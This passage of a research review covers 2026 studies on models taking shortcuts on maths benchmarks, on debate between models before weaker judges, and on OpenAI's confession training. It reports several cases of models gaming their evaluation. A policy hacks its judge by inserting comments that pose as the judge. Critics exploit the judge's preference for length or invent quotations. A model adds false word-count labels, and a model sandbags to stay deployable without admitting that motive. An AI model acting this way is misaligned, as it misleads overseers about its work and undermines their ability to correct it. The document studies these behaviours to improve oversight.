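GPT-5.5 had the most correct answers, but Kimi-K3 and Gemini each had more that didn't rely on a shortcut. Gemini's low shortcut figure may partly reflect the voting rule. Gemini was on the panel and couldn't judge its own work, so both other members had to agree before one of its solutions counted as a shortcut, while two votes out of three were enough for models outside the panel.

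Shortcuts were much more common on harder problems. The panel found them in 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. (These shares include solutions with wrong answers.)

The panel's accuracy is harder to establish. It agreed with expert labels on about 75% of 300 solutions, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for every model. If the same error rates applied everywhere, the panel would overstate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%, because false alarms would outnumber missed shortcuts. The error rates may not apply elsewhere, since the expert sample contained an unusually large number of suspicious solutions. The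 low figure for textbook problems shows that the panel seldom raised false alarms there.

People can also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. One problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. A model took the sixth root, got about 200,162, and tested nearby odd numbers until it found them. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it replaces the intended reasoning about numbers with a search. But a number has only one set of prime factors, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given number proves the answer. Someone who only needs the primes has no reason to object. The method does matter when the score is supposed to measure a particular skill, or when training will reinforce whatever produced the answer.

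To test whether the models could have solved the problems properly, the researchers also told three strong models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of problems solved correctly without a shortcut fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. So about 5 of the 8 points lost had come from shortcuts, and the models mostly declined those problems rather than solving them properly. The other 3 points were sound answers that the prompt had discouraged.

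Checking each step wouldn't necessarily catch such solutions, because every step in a search can be correct. Any fault lies in what the solution never tries to show.

### Letting another model find the fault

Some work is too long or too difficult for the judge to redo. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which AI models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge. The judge then decides whether a particular objection is right, which may be easier than finding the fault without help. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed.

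Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simple version of debate on programming and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They measured the judge's macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and wrong ones. In three of five pairings of models, debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The gain came mostly from catching more wrong answers, which lowered the false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference.

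Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked much less of the work themselves after hearing a critic. They summarised the disagreement instead of testing it, much as other judges accept a confident explanation. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a developer could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

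Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate in training with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a policy has time to learn the judge's weaknesses. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the debate runs, the same policy also played the critic, and was rewarded more in that role the less the judge accepted the solution.

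Without a critic, the policy soon learned to hack the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and accuracy rose and then fell. With a critic, the policy didn't develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak.

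Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% against 72.6% without one. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Two simpler remedies failed. Having the judge compare two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the policy set out its solution in numbered steps gave a lower peak followed by a rapid decline.

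The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs with no word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, although such a short limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They expect a critic to hack the judge unless the rules restrain it.

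When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic began to bluff by inventing quotations and putting words in capitals. Letting the policy reply to the critique then raised accuracy nearly to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from rebuttals, but they didn't train their models. Kenton and colleagues also found no benefit from rebuttals with the stronger judge. The training experiment covers only maths, where an objection is either right or wrong. Persuasive but unsound objections could be harder to dismiss in a dispute about an essay or a research plan.

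Human judges have had mixed success with debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, it showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance and had more room to improve, so comparing final accuracy is fairer than comparing the changes. Final accuracy was about 9 points higher with debate, but still not far above chance.

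Among the AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Having several AI judges vote or discuss the debate brought no significant improvement. In panels of similar judges, minorities gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

### Rewarding honest reports

The policy often has the best information about where its work falls short, but admitting a fault normally lowers its score. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's attempt to remove this penalty. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a confession, which lists what the task required and whether the answer met each requirement. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the score for the original answer stays the same whatever the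 confession admits. An agent that didn't mention a missing file in its summary could therefore report it in the confession without lowering the score for its answer.

The confession judge can also be fooled, but the researchers expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward. Suppose this judge accepts a false denial half the time and an honest admission backed by evidence 90% of the time. Denying the fault would then earn an average reward of 0.5, and admitting it would earn 0.9. Checking one admitted fault is also easier than searching the whole answer for faults.

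In one experiment, OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as 12 words and then 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, as if it had counted the words, whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the judge became worse at noticing when answers broke the word limits. The confessions became more accurate, eventually approaching 100%, even though the same judge scored them. In one confession, the model admitted that it had labelled its sentences with counts they didn't have.

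The researchers didn't run the same training without the confession reward, so it's unclear how much of this improvement came from the reward. A model's own failures may be easier for it to describe once it has learned an obvious trick, even if it isn't rewarded for describing them.

In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made the model more likely to say that it had failed a requirement rather than that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. There the model often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

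The argument for honesty is weakest when the confession reports no problem. Checking a false "all requirements met" is as hard as checking the original answer, so the confession doesn't make the judge's task easier. Confessions also fail more often when the model is confused than when it deliberately takes a shortcut, because it can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. The fixed format also covers only the questions included in it. In tests of whether a monitor could detect influences on a model's behaviour, such as a hint, the confession was often less useful than the model's reasoning, though it sometimes helped.
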